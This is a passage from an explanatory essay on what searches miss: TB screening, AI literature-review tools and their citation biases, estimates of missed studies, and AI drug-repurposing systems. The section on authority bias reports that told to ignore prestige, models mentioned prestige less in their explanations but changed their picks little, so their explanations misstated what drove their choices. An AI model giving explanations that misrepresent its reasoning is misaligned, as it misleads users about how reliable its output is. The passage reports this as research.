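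The number of chronic conditions a patient has is a better proxy for need than cost, but it still comes from medical records. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes has one fewer condition on file than they should, and someone who never sees a doctor has none. Correcting this would take something like a prevalence survey, with tests on a random sample of the insured.

### When finding disease does harm

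Doctors have good reason to be wary of looking harder for disease. It can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have made the patient ill, and treating such disease can only do harm. In South Korea, where many people had ultrasound scans of the neck during routine check-ups, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, while deaths from it hardly changed (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014). Most of these patients had all or part of the thyroid removed, and many will need hormone tablets for life.

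*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, which James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote for WHO in 1968, lists ten criteria for deciding when to screen. The disease should be an important problem, with an early stage that an acceptable test can detect. Doctors should understand how it develops, agree on whom to treat, and have a treatment and the facilities to provide it. The cost should be reasonable relative to total medical spending, and case-finding should be ongoing.

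TB fits several of these criteria well. It kills more than a million people a year, and treatment succeeds in about 90 percent of patients whose infection responds to the standard drugs. Unlike thyroid cancer, it also spreads, so finding it can help people other than the patient. The last criterion also fits the evidence from community screening, since all eight programmes that Horsburgh and colleagues reviewed screened their communities at least twice.

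It does less well on the others. Early TB can get worse or better by itself, and doctors can't reliably predict which. Treatment takes months, and the drugs can damage the liver. People who feel well are also less willing to start treatment and less likely to finish it, according to a commentary that SPS summarises. Across 41 national surveys, 47 percent of households affected by TB faced costs above a fifth of their yearly income. Facilities are also short. Only 42 percent of the people estimated to have developed TB resistant to rifampicin, the most important drug, started treatment for it in 2025. Horsburgh and colleagues warn that successful screening could overwhelm a weak programme.

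As screening reduces the number of TB cases, false positives make up a larger share of positive results. Suppose a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 2 in 1,000 healthy people. Among 100,000 people with Ca Mau's first-year TB rate, it would find 389 patients and wrongly flag about 200 others. At the fourth-year rate, it would still wrongly flag about 200 but find only 126 patients. A second test can remove most of these errors, and the Vietnamese teams followed up positive results with an X-ray and a laboratory culture. X-raying people first also helps, because fewer healthy people get the sputum test. In the threshold example, a test with this error rate would wrongly flag about 20 people if all 10,000 took it, and about two if only the 1,000 with the highest scores did.

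It is harder to tell whether the patients found in Ca Mau were better off. Treating people with TB lowers the number who have it, even if some would have recovered anyway, so the 44 percent reduction can't rule out overdiagnosis. A fall in new infections would be better evidence, because it would show that screening protected other people. Marks and colleagues planned to look for this in children born in 2012, and found no benefit. Infection was slightly more common in the screening districts, at 3.3 percent compared with 2.6 percent, though the confidence interval ran from a 30 percent reduction to more than a doubling. An analysis of children born between 2004 and 2011 found that infection was half as common in the screening districts. That result is encouraging, but the researchers added the analysis after the planned one found no benefit, so it deserves less weight.

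Screening whole communities seems worthwhile where TB is as common as it was in Ca Mau and patients can get treatment. The case for it weakens as the disease becomes rarer, and a trial with new infections and deaths as its main outcomes would better show at what prevalence screening stops being worthwhile.

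## Estimating what a literature review missed

Nobody has a full list of the studies on a medical question, just as nobody has a full list of undiagnosed patients. A systematic review tries to find all the relevant studies using a repeatable method, then combines their results to help doctors and health services decide what to do. Many reviews take more than a year. AI tools can now summarize the literature in minutes, but a reader of a summary with 30 references can't tell from it whether there were 35 relevant studies or 300.

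### What reviewers decide before they search

Suppose a team wants to know whether exercise classes prevent falls among older people. Before searching, it writes down four choices that determine its target list.

The review's question specifies which outcomes count. A health service that pays for the classes may care most about broken hips, which are expensive to treat, while the people who attend may care more about feeling safe enough to go out. A review of fractures will leave out studies that measured only confidence.

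The choice of databases depends partly on what the team's institution subscribes to. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* took 302 citations from published reviews and checked how many a team could have found by searching only two large medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase, and the reference lists of the papers they returned. A team could have found 280 this way. The other 22 were 12 abstracts that neither database indexed, eight journal articles, a book chapter and an unpublished study from a manufacturer.

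Teams may also include only studies in languages they can read. This saves the cost of translation but leaves out trials published only in, say, Chinese or Portuguese. Finally, teams set inclusion criteria for the kinds of study they accept. Accepting only randomised trials makes the evidence more reliable but leaves the review with little evidence on treatments that nobody paid to test in a trial.

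PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, requires authors to document their databases, queries and filters, so readers can at least see these choices and object to them. Elicit, which sells an AI research tool, tells its customers about this requirement.

### One sentence typed into an AI tool

Now suppose somebody types "Do exercise classes prevent falls?" into Asta, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, describe what happens next:

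1. The software rewrites the question as two queries, one based on keywords and one on meaning.
2. It runs the first query on about 108 million abstracts and the second on short passages from over 12 million open-access papers. Both collections belong to one database, Semantic Scholar.
3. From up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, it keeps the 50 passages that rank as most relevant.
4. It extracts quotes from these, sorts them into themes and writes a report with citations.

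The user has made none of the four choices that the team made. Asta sets the database to Semantic Scholar, which excludes anything outside it. The 50-passage limit ends the search whether the literature contains 20 relevant studies or 2,000. Nobody has said whether fractures or confidence should count, so the answer depends on which passages match the wording.

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta the same ten questions about the study of science twice, four days apart. For one question, the second report cited 21 of the 22 papers cited in the first, but for another it cited only 13 of 38. In half the queries, the report cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant, so some selection happens at a stage the user can't see. Asta's summaries aren't meant to be exhaustive, and its separate paper-finding function is more so. But *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) points out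 that a researcher who relies on an AI search may not notice that essential material is missing, and calls this "a completely silent bias".

### Preference for famous papers

Researchers tend to cite papers that are already highly cited, and language models seem to do this more strongly. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn et al., 2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a paper for each gap. About 64 percent of the suggested papers existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst et al., 2025) found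 the same preference across scientific fields, using GPT-4o and 10,000 papers.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models in four fields. The median citation count of the real papers they suggested ran from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, which usually has many citations. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) compared models' recommendations with a field's key literature instead and found that the recommended papers had fewer citations, though the models still preferred highly cited papers to others. The two results are compatible if the papers models suggest have more citations than a typical paper but fewer than the key literature.

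These models worked from memory, whereas a research tool works from real search results. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They gave eight models a question and ten computer-science papers, with titles, abstracts, authors, venues and citation counts, and asked for the best one. Then they swapped the prestige details between high- and low-ranked papers but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The models changed their pick in 39.2 percent of cases.

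Some of those changes may be chance, since a model at its default settings can give different answers to the same prompt. The direction of the shift is better evidence of the swap's effect. High-prestige papers made up 30 percent of the candidates. They received 52.1 percent of the picks when shown with their real details, but only 32.5 percent after the swap. Stronger models were less affected. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed 22 to 27 percent of their picks, while five small open models changed 33 to 63 percent.

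Telling the models to judge only the abstract reduced changed picks from 44.2 to 31.4 percent. A milder instruction to disregard fame and citation counts reduced them only to 41.9 percent, even though the models mentioned prestige less than half as often in their explanations. A user who read the explanations would have thought the instruction had worked much better than it did.

A preference for famous papers makes a review less complete. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried to predict which papers human-written reviews cite, and found that weighting by citation counts generally lowered recall. This preference matters most when a tool keeps only the top-ranked papers, as Asta does, and hardly matters if a team reads every paper its search returns. Asta does cite some papers that aren't famous. In the first round of its reports, 56 of the 262 references had more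 than 100 citations and 28 had none.

### Paywalls, old books and poorer countries

Many AI research systems can read only papers that are free to everyone. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes one such system, warns that the system may miss about half the relevant literature in some fields. The share of papers that are open access is above 80 percent in astronomy and tropical medicine, 50 to 55 percent in biomedical research and below 10 percent in pharmacy and chemical engineering, though some of these figures date from 2018. A question about drug manufacturing is therefore much more likely to get a partial answer than one about malaria, and the answer may not show that anything is missing.

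In Naser's test, 77 to 92 percent of the real papers that models suggested were open access, compared with 50 to 55 percent of the literature. The models had no search tool, so the skew probably came from their training data. *Writing literature reviews with AI* adds that AI-written reviews tend to leave out books, book chapters and older work, because these are often not online.

There is less evidence about language and geography. Naser cites a study of four models in which more than 80 percent of the references were false when the prompt mentioned lower-income countries. None of the experiments above compared studies in different languages, so they can't show how often a question in English fails to retrieve a relevant trial in Chinese.

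### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Reviewers can do the same with papers. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers, a second finds 50, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40 of the first search's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all relevant papers, its 50 papers imply a total of 75. In symbols,

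N = M × n / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

where M and n are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. The team has 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 papers in hand, so it has probably missed about five. A variant for small samples, which Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) give in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* searches, puts the total at 74.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 81. The team may have missed nothing, or as many as 11 papers.

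Spoor and colleagues used the method on trial reports published in *Diabetic Medicine* from 1984 to 1994. They compared a MEDLINE search with a hand search and estimated that the two together had missed two of 160 reports. The estimate can be much less precise when the searches overlap less. In a critical care review, Lane, Dykeman and Ferri estimated that they had found 38 of 48 relevant articles, but the interval for the total ran from 39 to 131.

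The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. This assumption often fails because some papers are easier to find than others. In the following example, the second search finds five-sixths of the prominent papers and one-sixth of the obscure ones, whether or not the first search found them. The numbers in the example are averages.

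| | Papers that exist | First search | Second search | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent | 48 | 45 | 40 | 37.5 |
| Obscure | 60 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| All | 108 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 75, but the team has now missed 38 papers, not five. The overlap is large because both searches did well on the prominent papers. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one search covers mainly English journals and the other mainly Chinese ones, few papers will appear in both.

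Running two AI models therefore doesn't reliably give two independent searches. All ten of Naser's models favoured open-access and highly cited papers, so they would tend to miss the same obscure ones. Repeating a search with the same tool is worse. On the question where Asta's two reports overlapped least, they cited 38 and 29 papers, with 13 in common, which gives an estimated total of 85 (38 × 29 ÷ 13). But both runs used the same database and ranking method, so 85 is at best an estimate of how many papers Asta tends to cite on the subject.

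*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) is more optimistic, calling independence a good assumption in many cases. With three or more searches, statisticians can try to model the dependence between them, but the estimate then depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews for which researchers compared a hand-picked model with an automatically selected one. The two models gave estimates of 82 and 127 missing articles for the first review, and 140 and 188 for the second.

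### Sampling the unread pile

A database search often returns thousands of papers, and a team may stop before it has screened them all. It can then check a random sample of the rest. Suppose 5,000 papers remain, and the team reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If 1 percent of the pile were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant papers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the pile is relevant. (A handy shortcut for this upper bound is 3 divided by the sample size.)

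Unlike capture-recapture, this method doesn't require independent searches, and obscure papers are as likely to enter the sample as famous ones. But 1 percent of 5,000 is 50 papers. If the team has already found 70, its recall could be as low as 70 / 120, or 58 percent, even though the sample contained no relevant papers. The upper bound on missed papers also grows with the size of the pile, so the same sample result from a pile of 146,000 would put it at about 1,450.

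The bound holds only if whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant paper in it. In one test described below, human screeners caught 81.7 percent of the relevant papers. At that rate, the upper bound for the 5,000 papers would rise from 50 to about 61.

### Rules for when to stop screening

Screening software usually works by active learning. A reviewer labels a few papers as relevant or irrelevant, a model learns from the labels and ranks the rest, the reviewer labels the top ones, and the model learns again. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) reports that good systems find every relevant paper after the reviewer has read 5 to 40 percent of the collection, but the reviewer doesn't know when that has happened. Many reviewers stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant papers in a row, which often misses many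 relevant papers or saves little work.

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposed a statistical test for when to stop screening. The reviewer picks a target, such as 95 percent recall. The software then calculates how likely the recent run of mostly irrelevant papers would be if the review had not yet reached the target. Once that probability falls below 5 percent, the reviewer can stop.

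For the team with 70 relevant papers and 5,000 unread ones, recall would be below 95 percent if at least four relevant papers remained. The team would have to read a random sample of about 2,600 papers, more than half the pile, to bring the chance of missing all four below 5 percent. If it had already found 700 relevant papers, it would need to rule out 37 remaining ones, and about 390 irrelevant papers in a row would be enough. The test saves much less work for small reviews.

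In one version of the method, the reviewer switches to random sampling near the end. In another, the reviewer keeps screening the papers the software ranks highest, and the test treats them as random draws. The second version is cautious as long as the ranking works better than chance, because the highest-ranked papers should then include more relevant ones than a random sample would.

Bron and colleagues use several models to choose papers and estimate the total number of relevant papers with a capture-recapture formula. Their method did well in simulations on several datasets. However, the models learn from the same reviewer's labels, so they may miss the same unusual papers.

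Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, question whether recall is the right target. A reader may want to know only whether a diagnostic test is good enough, and a few large studies can settle that. Their Confidence Boundary rule stops when the 95 percent confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely on one side of a threshold. They compared it with older rules on 135 outcomes from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international health research organisation. The table shows results for whether a test detects more than 75 percent of people with a disease.

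| Rule | When it stops | Recall | Papers left unread | Same conclusion as full evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target (3) | The ranking has found three relevant papers chosen earlier at random | 99.9% | 48.6% | 99.6% |
| SCAL (0.9) | It reaches a target based on an estimated total | 98.2% | 56.0% | 100% |
| Knee (2) | New finds slow down sharply | 90.9% | 74.7% | 98.1% |
| Confidence Boundary | The answer looks settled | 41.5% | 74.1% | 92.6% |

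The last row shows that a review can miss more than half the relevant studies and still usually reach the same conclusion. But on this question the older Knee rule saved as much reading and was right more often. Confidence Boundary did better on false positives. It left 85.3 percent of papers unread, compared with 74.7 percent for Knee, and agreed with the full evidence 97 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent for Knee.

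Somebody also has to choose the threshold. A test that misses a quarter of patients might be acceptable if it is cheap and easy to repeat, but perhaps not for a disease that kills quickly. If the review stops once there is enough evidence to show whether a test catches 75 percent of patients, a doctor who needs one that catches 95 percent may not have enough evidence to judge it.

### AI reviews compared with human ones

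*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduces otto-SR, the best-known automated system, which screens papers, extracts their data and judges their risk of bias. Across 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7 percent of the papers that the original reviewers had included, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7 percent. Both correctly rejected about 98 percent of the rest. otto-SR also extracted data more accurately, at 93.1 percent compared with 79.7 percent.

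The system then repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that Cao estimates would ordinarily take about 12 work-years. According to the current abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. After people checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Some of the 50 extra studies may be too recent for the original authors to have found, but the changed results show that missing studies can matter.

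If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1 percent of irrelevant papers, as in the first test, people would still have had about 3,000 irrelevant papers to check from the 146,276 citations in the Cochrane reviews. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since the system was still unreleased in 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

The screening test measures how well otto-SR sorts the citations it receives, not whether the search found the right ones. The evidence on AI searching is more mixed. Elicit reported in May 2026 that its search had 95 percent recall across 994 Cochrane reviews. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, an earlier independent test on four reviews, found 37.9 percent recall for Elicit, compared with 93.5 percent for the original searches, though Elicit found some included studies that those searches had missed.

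Elicit may have improved a great deal between the tests. The earlier version also seems to have returned short lists, since about 40 percent of its results were relevant, compared with under 8 percent for the original searches. A search can raise its recall by returning more papers.

The scoring method probably matters too. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* describes what appears to be an earlier round of Elicit's test, on 888 reviews. The testers used each review's title as the query and counted only included studies with a working DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give to articles. Missing the manufacturer's unpublished study in the diagnostic reviews would therefore probably not have lowered the score. In both tests, missing a study that the human reviewers had also missed couldn't lower the score.

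### What Cochrane and its partners require

In 2024, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and Bond reported in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that review guidelines did not yet allow software to replace human screening, because of uncertainty about missed studies. In November 2025, Cochrane and three partner organisations published joint rules (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*). Under these rules, people must oversee the AI, and authors must report any use of it that makes or suggests judgements. Developers should publish enough about their tools for others to decide whether to use them.

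NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a library's summary of the statement, says that authors remain responsible for the review and must demonstrate that AI will not compromise it. Checking a random sample of the papers the AI rejected would be a good way to do this, provided the team reports the upper bound on misses as well as the number it found. The developer of a tool like Asta would also need to disclose which database the tool searches, how many passages it keeps and how it ranks them. Otherwise authors can't explain what the tool left out, even if they report using it.

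### Studies and questions outside the estimate

Capture-recapture and random samples of the unread pile, like the estimates for fuzzing, leave out anything the searches could not have found. The manufacturer's unpublished study was in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, so two searches of those databases could overlap perfectly and give an estimate of zero missed studies.

Reviewers can look for such studies by writing to manufacturers, checking trial registers and asking experts. *Modular literature review* describes a team that ran 29 extra searches and found four records it had probably missed. One concerned an ongoing study, and another reported the relevant outcomes in the full article but not the abstract. An international panel of experts suggested no studies that the team didn't already have. This is reassuring, but experts are more likely to know prominent papers than obscure ones.

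A recall estimate cannot detect a question that the team never asked. In the exercise class example, a team that looks only for fractures could find every study of fractures and have perfect recall. Studies of whether people feel safe enough to leave the house would count as irrelevant in both searches and in the random sample. An AI tool that applied the same criteria could screen those papers faster, but it would also reject them. To avoid this, the team would have to ask older people which outcomes matter to them before writing the criteria.

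## Which diseases get into AI drug screening

In drug discovery, somebody usually picks the disease before the search begins, so a compound that would have treated a different disease goes unnoticed. Software can now score every approved drug against every known disease, but laboratory tests and clinical trials are still slow and expensive, so somebody still has to choose which drug-disease pairs to test.

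### From a disease to a laboratory test

In computational drug screening, software predicts which compounds in a large collection might treat a disease, and a laboratory tests the most promising. Liu, Catacutan and colleagues (2023) searched this way for a drug against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and resists many antibiotics. They exposed it to about 7,500 molecules, recorded which ones stopped its growth, and trained a neural network on the results. The network then scored 6,680 other molecules. The team tested 240 that had high scores and didn't look like known antibiotics, and nine worked. One, abaucin, acts on *A. baumannii* and very little else.

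Each step of a screen leaves something out:

| Step | Who usually decides | What falls out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | A company, funder or head of a laboratory | All other diseases |
| Target or assay | Biologists | Diseases that nobody can imitate in a dish |
| Compound library | Whoever stocks or sells the compounds | Molecules nobody has made or can buy |
| Score | The model's developers | Compounds unlike the ones that worked in the training data |
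| Hits to test | The laboratory, within its budget | Everything below the cut-off |

A target is a molecule that a drug is meant to act on, and an assay is a laboratory test of whether a compound has the desired effect. If the target's shape is known, software can predict how tightly each compound will bind to it. Liu and colleagues instead used an assay of bacterial growth, so they could not have found a compound that makes the bacterium harmless but lets it grow.

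### Company pipelines and public lists

A company chooses diseases largely by expected return, so v in the ranking rule is future revenue. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015, from more than 100 companies built around AI. About half of the studies were on cancer, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

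This count is rough. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that much of the underlying data comes from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" can mean anything from using AI in one step to using it throughout. The concentration on cancer is probably real, though it doesn't show that AI works better there. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes it largely to the abundance of data on kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs block. Revenue may still be part of the explanation, since the data is abundant partly because companies expected to make money from cancer drugs.

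Expected returns also determine whether companies look for new uses for existing drugs. A company has good reason to do so early in a drug's patent life, but once cheap generic copies are about to arrive, it can't recover the cost of another trial. David Fajgenbaum, a physician who co-founded the nonprofit Every Cure, told a public meeting in August 2026 that more than 80 percent of approved drugs are already generic (transcript in Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Drug Repurposing*, 2026).

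Public lists rank diseases or germs by need instead. In 2017 WHO published a list of the bacteria for which the world most needs new antibiotics, with drug-resistant *A. baumannii* in the top group. Anyone can read such a list and object to it. The 2017 list, for example, left out tuberculosis because WHO already considered it a priority, and some researchers worried that this would draw attention away from the disease. The 2024 edition put rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis in the top group. However, WHO doesn't pay anyone to work on the bacteria it lists.

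### How Every Cure chooses from 74 million pairs

The third approach is to score every drug against every disease. Every Cure counts more than 4,000 approved drugs and about 18,500 diseases, which makes roughly 74 million pairs. Its software starts from a knowledge graph, a network of known relationships among drugs, genes, proteins, symptoms and diseases. It learns what existing treatments look like in this network and scores every other pair from 0 to 1 for how likely the drug is to treat the disease.

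Fajgenbaum said that reviewers had looked at almost 15,000 ideas in the previous year and a half, nearly all of them from the software. That is about one pair in 5,000. Several hundred went on to a review lasting a couple of days, and the best of those got a "deep dive" of several months. A scientific advisory council then decides which ones become programmes. In August, 14 programmes were active, three of them in laboratory studies.

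The order of the scores therefore matters a great deal, but some drugs and diseases score high in almost every combination. Every Cure's *Matrix transformation* calls them "frequent flyers". Suppose one anti-inflammatory drug scores above 0.95 with 400 diseases, while another drug's best score is 0.93, with a single disease. A reviewer who reads from the top would see 400 pairs with the first drug before reaching the second. Every Cure adjusts the scores by rank to reduce this effect, so less obvious pairs can move up.

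A high score means only that the drug may work. The University of Pennsylvania's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project*, which built a tool for Every Cure and others, therefore gives each pair several component scores, such as unmet medical need and economic feasibility, and combines them in a weighted average. For example:

| | Biological plausibility | Unmet need | Economic feasibility | Equal weights | Half the weight on need |
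| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pair Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

X ranks first when the weights are equal, and Y ranks first when unmet need gets half the weight. The developers originally planned to fix the weights with the help of experts, but they now let users set their own because a fixed formula "fails to account for varying priorities". An earlier version of the tool had scored only about 50,000 of 5.7 million possible pairs, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Repurposing Impact Project*, so users could apply their priorities to less than 1 percent of them.

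Every Cure also has a community panel that sets priorities among the most promising pairs, so it can move a neglected disease up only if that disease already has a promising pair. Fajgenbaum says the aim is to find the best opportunity across all drugs and diseases, rather than the best drug for each disease. This is a sensible way to help the most people with a small staff. But if the best drug for some disease scores 0.6, that pair may never reach a reviewer, even if the patients have nothing else to try.

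The software gave the cancer drug lenalidomide a high score for Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body. Every Cure worked with a doctor on the evidence, and an American network of cancer centres now recommends lenalidomide with a steroid as a preferred first treatment.

### TxGNN's tests on diseases with no treatment

Every Cure's programmes are too recent to show how well a full grid works for diseases with no drug. Tests of an older model, TxGNN, are more informative. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained TxGNN on a knowledge graph with about 8 million links, covering 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs and drug candidates. The graph contained 9,388 known treatments, and 92 percent of the diseases had none.

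For a disease with no treatment, TxGNN borrows from similar diseases:

1. It lists the genes, symptoms, environmental exposures and other diseases that the graph links directly to the disease.
2. It counts how many of these each other disease shares, and picks the diseases that share the most.
3. It averages what it has learned about those diseases, giving more weight to the ones that share more. If disease A shares six links and disease B shares two, A gets 75 percent of the weight and B gets 25 percent.
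4. It mixes this average with what it knows about the disease itself, then scores every drug.

Huang and colleagues first tested TxGNN the way most earlier researchers had tested their models, by hiding some known drug–disease pairs and checking whether the model ranked them highly. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every true treatment ranks above every false one. TxGNN scored 0.913, and the best of eight other methods scored 0.873. But this test is fairly easy, because a model trained on data showing that one antidepressant works for depression can predict that a similar one will too.

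For a harder test, the researchers removed every treatment for randomly chosen diseases. TxGNN then scored 19 percent higher than the next best method. For the hardest test, they removed all treatments for a whole group of related diseases, such as anaemias or cancers, along with some of the other information in the graph. TxGNN still came first in all nine groups, leading by 0.5 to 59 percent.

These results show that the model can work without known drugs for a disease, but they are less informative about diseases that nobody has studied much. Huang and colleagues could check the model's answers only on diseases with a known treatment, which make up just 8 percent of the total, and somebody had usually studied those diseases closely enough to find one. They removed some of that knowledge from the graph, and report that the model still performed well when they cut a disease's links to a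 minimum. But deleting facts about a well-known disease may not reproduce the graph's record of an obscure one, where the few facts could also be wrong.

The researchers also compared TxGNN's suggestions with the records of 1.27 million patients in a New York health system, to see whether doctors were already prescribing the suggested drugs off-label. On a logarithmic scale of how strongly a drug and a disease are associated in the records, the model's top suggestions averaged 2.26, compared with 1.09 overall and 2.92 for approved treatments. So the top suggestions resemble what doctors already prescribe. However, the check favors uses that doctors have already thought of, and it covered only 478 diseases, under 3 percent of those in the grid.

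Another check used ten drug approvals made after the model's data ended. The model generally ranked the new drugs favourably, but placed only two in the top 5 percent for their disease. The top 5 percent of 7,957 drugs is about 400, so a laboratory that could test only 20 might have missed even those two. Later researchers have tried to improve the model's inputs. *CellAwareGNN*, for example, builds on TxGNN by adding data from single cells.

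### Diseases with few links

A full grid gives every disease on the list a score, which removes one kind of coverage gap, but the evidence suggests that much of the gap then moves to diseases with little data. TxGNN makes up for sparse data by borrowing from similar diseases. If its graph records only one gene for a disease, hundreds of other diseases may share that gene equally, and the model has no good way to choose among them. If the graph records nothing, the model has nothing to borrow. Huang and colleagues report that they added the borrowing step because models of this type predict substantially worse in tests that imitate the sparse knowledge about rare diseases. Many of the most neglected diseases are infections, and Huang and colleagues also warn that the graph may lack information on how germs interact with the body, which a model needs to find drugs for infectious diseases.

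Even a rare disease can benefit from AI drug screening. When a patient with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, was preparing for hospice care, Every Cure's software gave high scores to several multiple myeloma drugs, and the treatment saved the patient's life. Myeloma is a well-studied cancer, and both diseases involve abnormal plasma cells. This kind of screening can probably do much more for a rare disease with a well-studied relative than for a common disease whose biology is poorly understood.

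Outsiders could check how far this is true, because Every Cure publishes its lists of drugs and diseases, its graph and its latest scores. They could sort the diseases by their number of links in the graph and see how often the least connected ones appear among the top-scoring pairs. If those diseases hardly ever appear, the reason could still be that no existing drug would help them. Finding out would require testing some drugs on those diseases regardless of their scores, much as the IRS audits some returns at random.

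### How Robin came to work on macular degeneration

Agents can now do much of the reading and reasoning in a drug search. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse. As input, the researchers gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision.

Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory assay. A language model compared them in pairs, and the top-ranked proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 drugs and ranked them in the same way. People tested five of the top candidates, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs. In the second round, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, had the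 largest effect. Robin's analysis found that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a person's analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", but this leaves out the choice of disease. Ghareeb and colleagues justify choosing dry macular degeneration by saying that it is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries and has few treatments, and they cite American patient numbers. Those are good reasons to work on it, but someone who started from blindness in poor countries might well have chosen a different disease.

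Experts' preferences also influenced the ranking. The developers asked experts to compare drug proposals, then had a model turn their choices into instructions for the judge. These instructions give the highest priority to existing evidence. The instructions for choosing an assay favour simple ones that are quick to read. If Robin had also picked the disease, the same criteria would probably have led it to a well-studied one with an easy cell test, just as Fujimura's agent kept ending up with satellite data. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells in the assay, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available.

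*Nature* published the work, which included further tests in human retinal cells, in May 2026. No patient has taken ripasudil for this disease as part of the project. The researchers say the treatment still needs preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia.

### Research effort compared with disease burden

Robin reads published papers, and TxGNN learned from a graph compiled from published research, so both depend on what scientists have chosen to study. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros et al., 2020) compared the number of papers on each disease with its burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Diseases more common in rich countries got about ten times as much research attention as those more common in poor countries.

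The study found that industry's research had much the same focus as public research, so profit does not easily explain the difference. Citations may be part of the reason. In middle-income countries, papers on diseases that mainly affect poorer populations received fewer citations, which gives scientists there some career incentive to study the diseases of rich countries. Counting papers is a crude measure of effort, since a large trial and a short case report each count once, but a tenfold difference is too large for this to explain. The difference affects the data that any screening model learns from, as does the neglect of many human genes.

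Funding figures also give little reason to expect the difference to shrink soon. Impact Global Health's G-FINDER survey recorded $3.7 billion in funding for neglected disease research in 2023, down from a peak of $4.7 billion in 2018, according to Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*. Governments provided 63 percent of the 2023 total, their lowest share on record, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Some diseases did better, with tuberculosis's share of vaccine funding rising from 5 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2023.

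The same Devex article cites an estimate that each dollar spent on neglected-disease research returns $405 to society. The estimate includes products not yet invented, so the exact figure is unreliable, but even a tenth of that return would justify more spending. Companies rarely invest because little of the return goes to them. DNDi, a nonprofit that develops drugs for neglected diseases, says private investors seldom contribute unless a partnership like its own attracts them with public and philanthropic support.

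### Paying for drugs or improving the search

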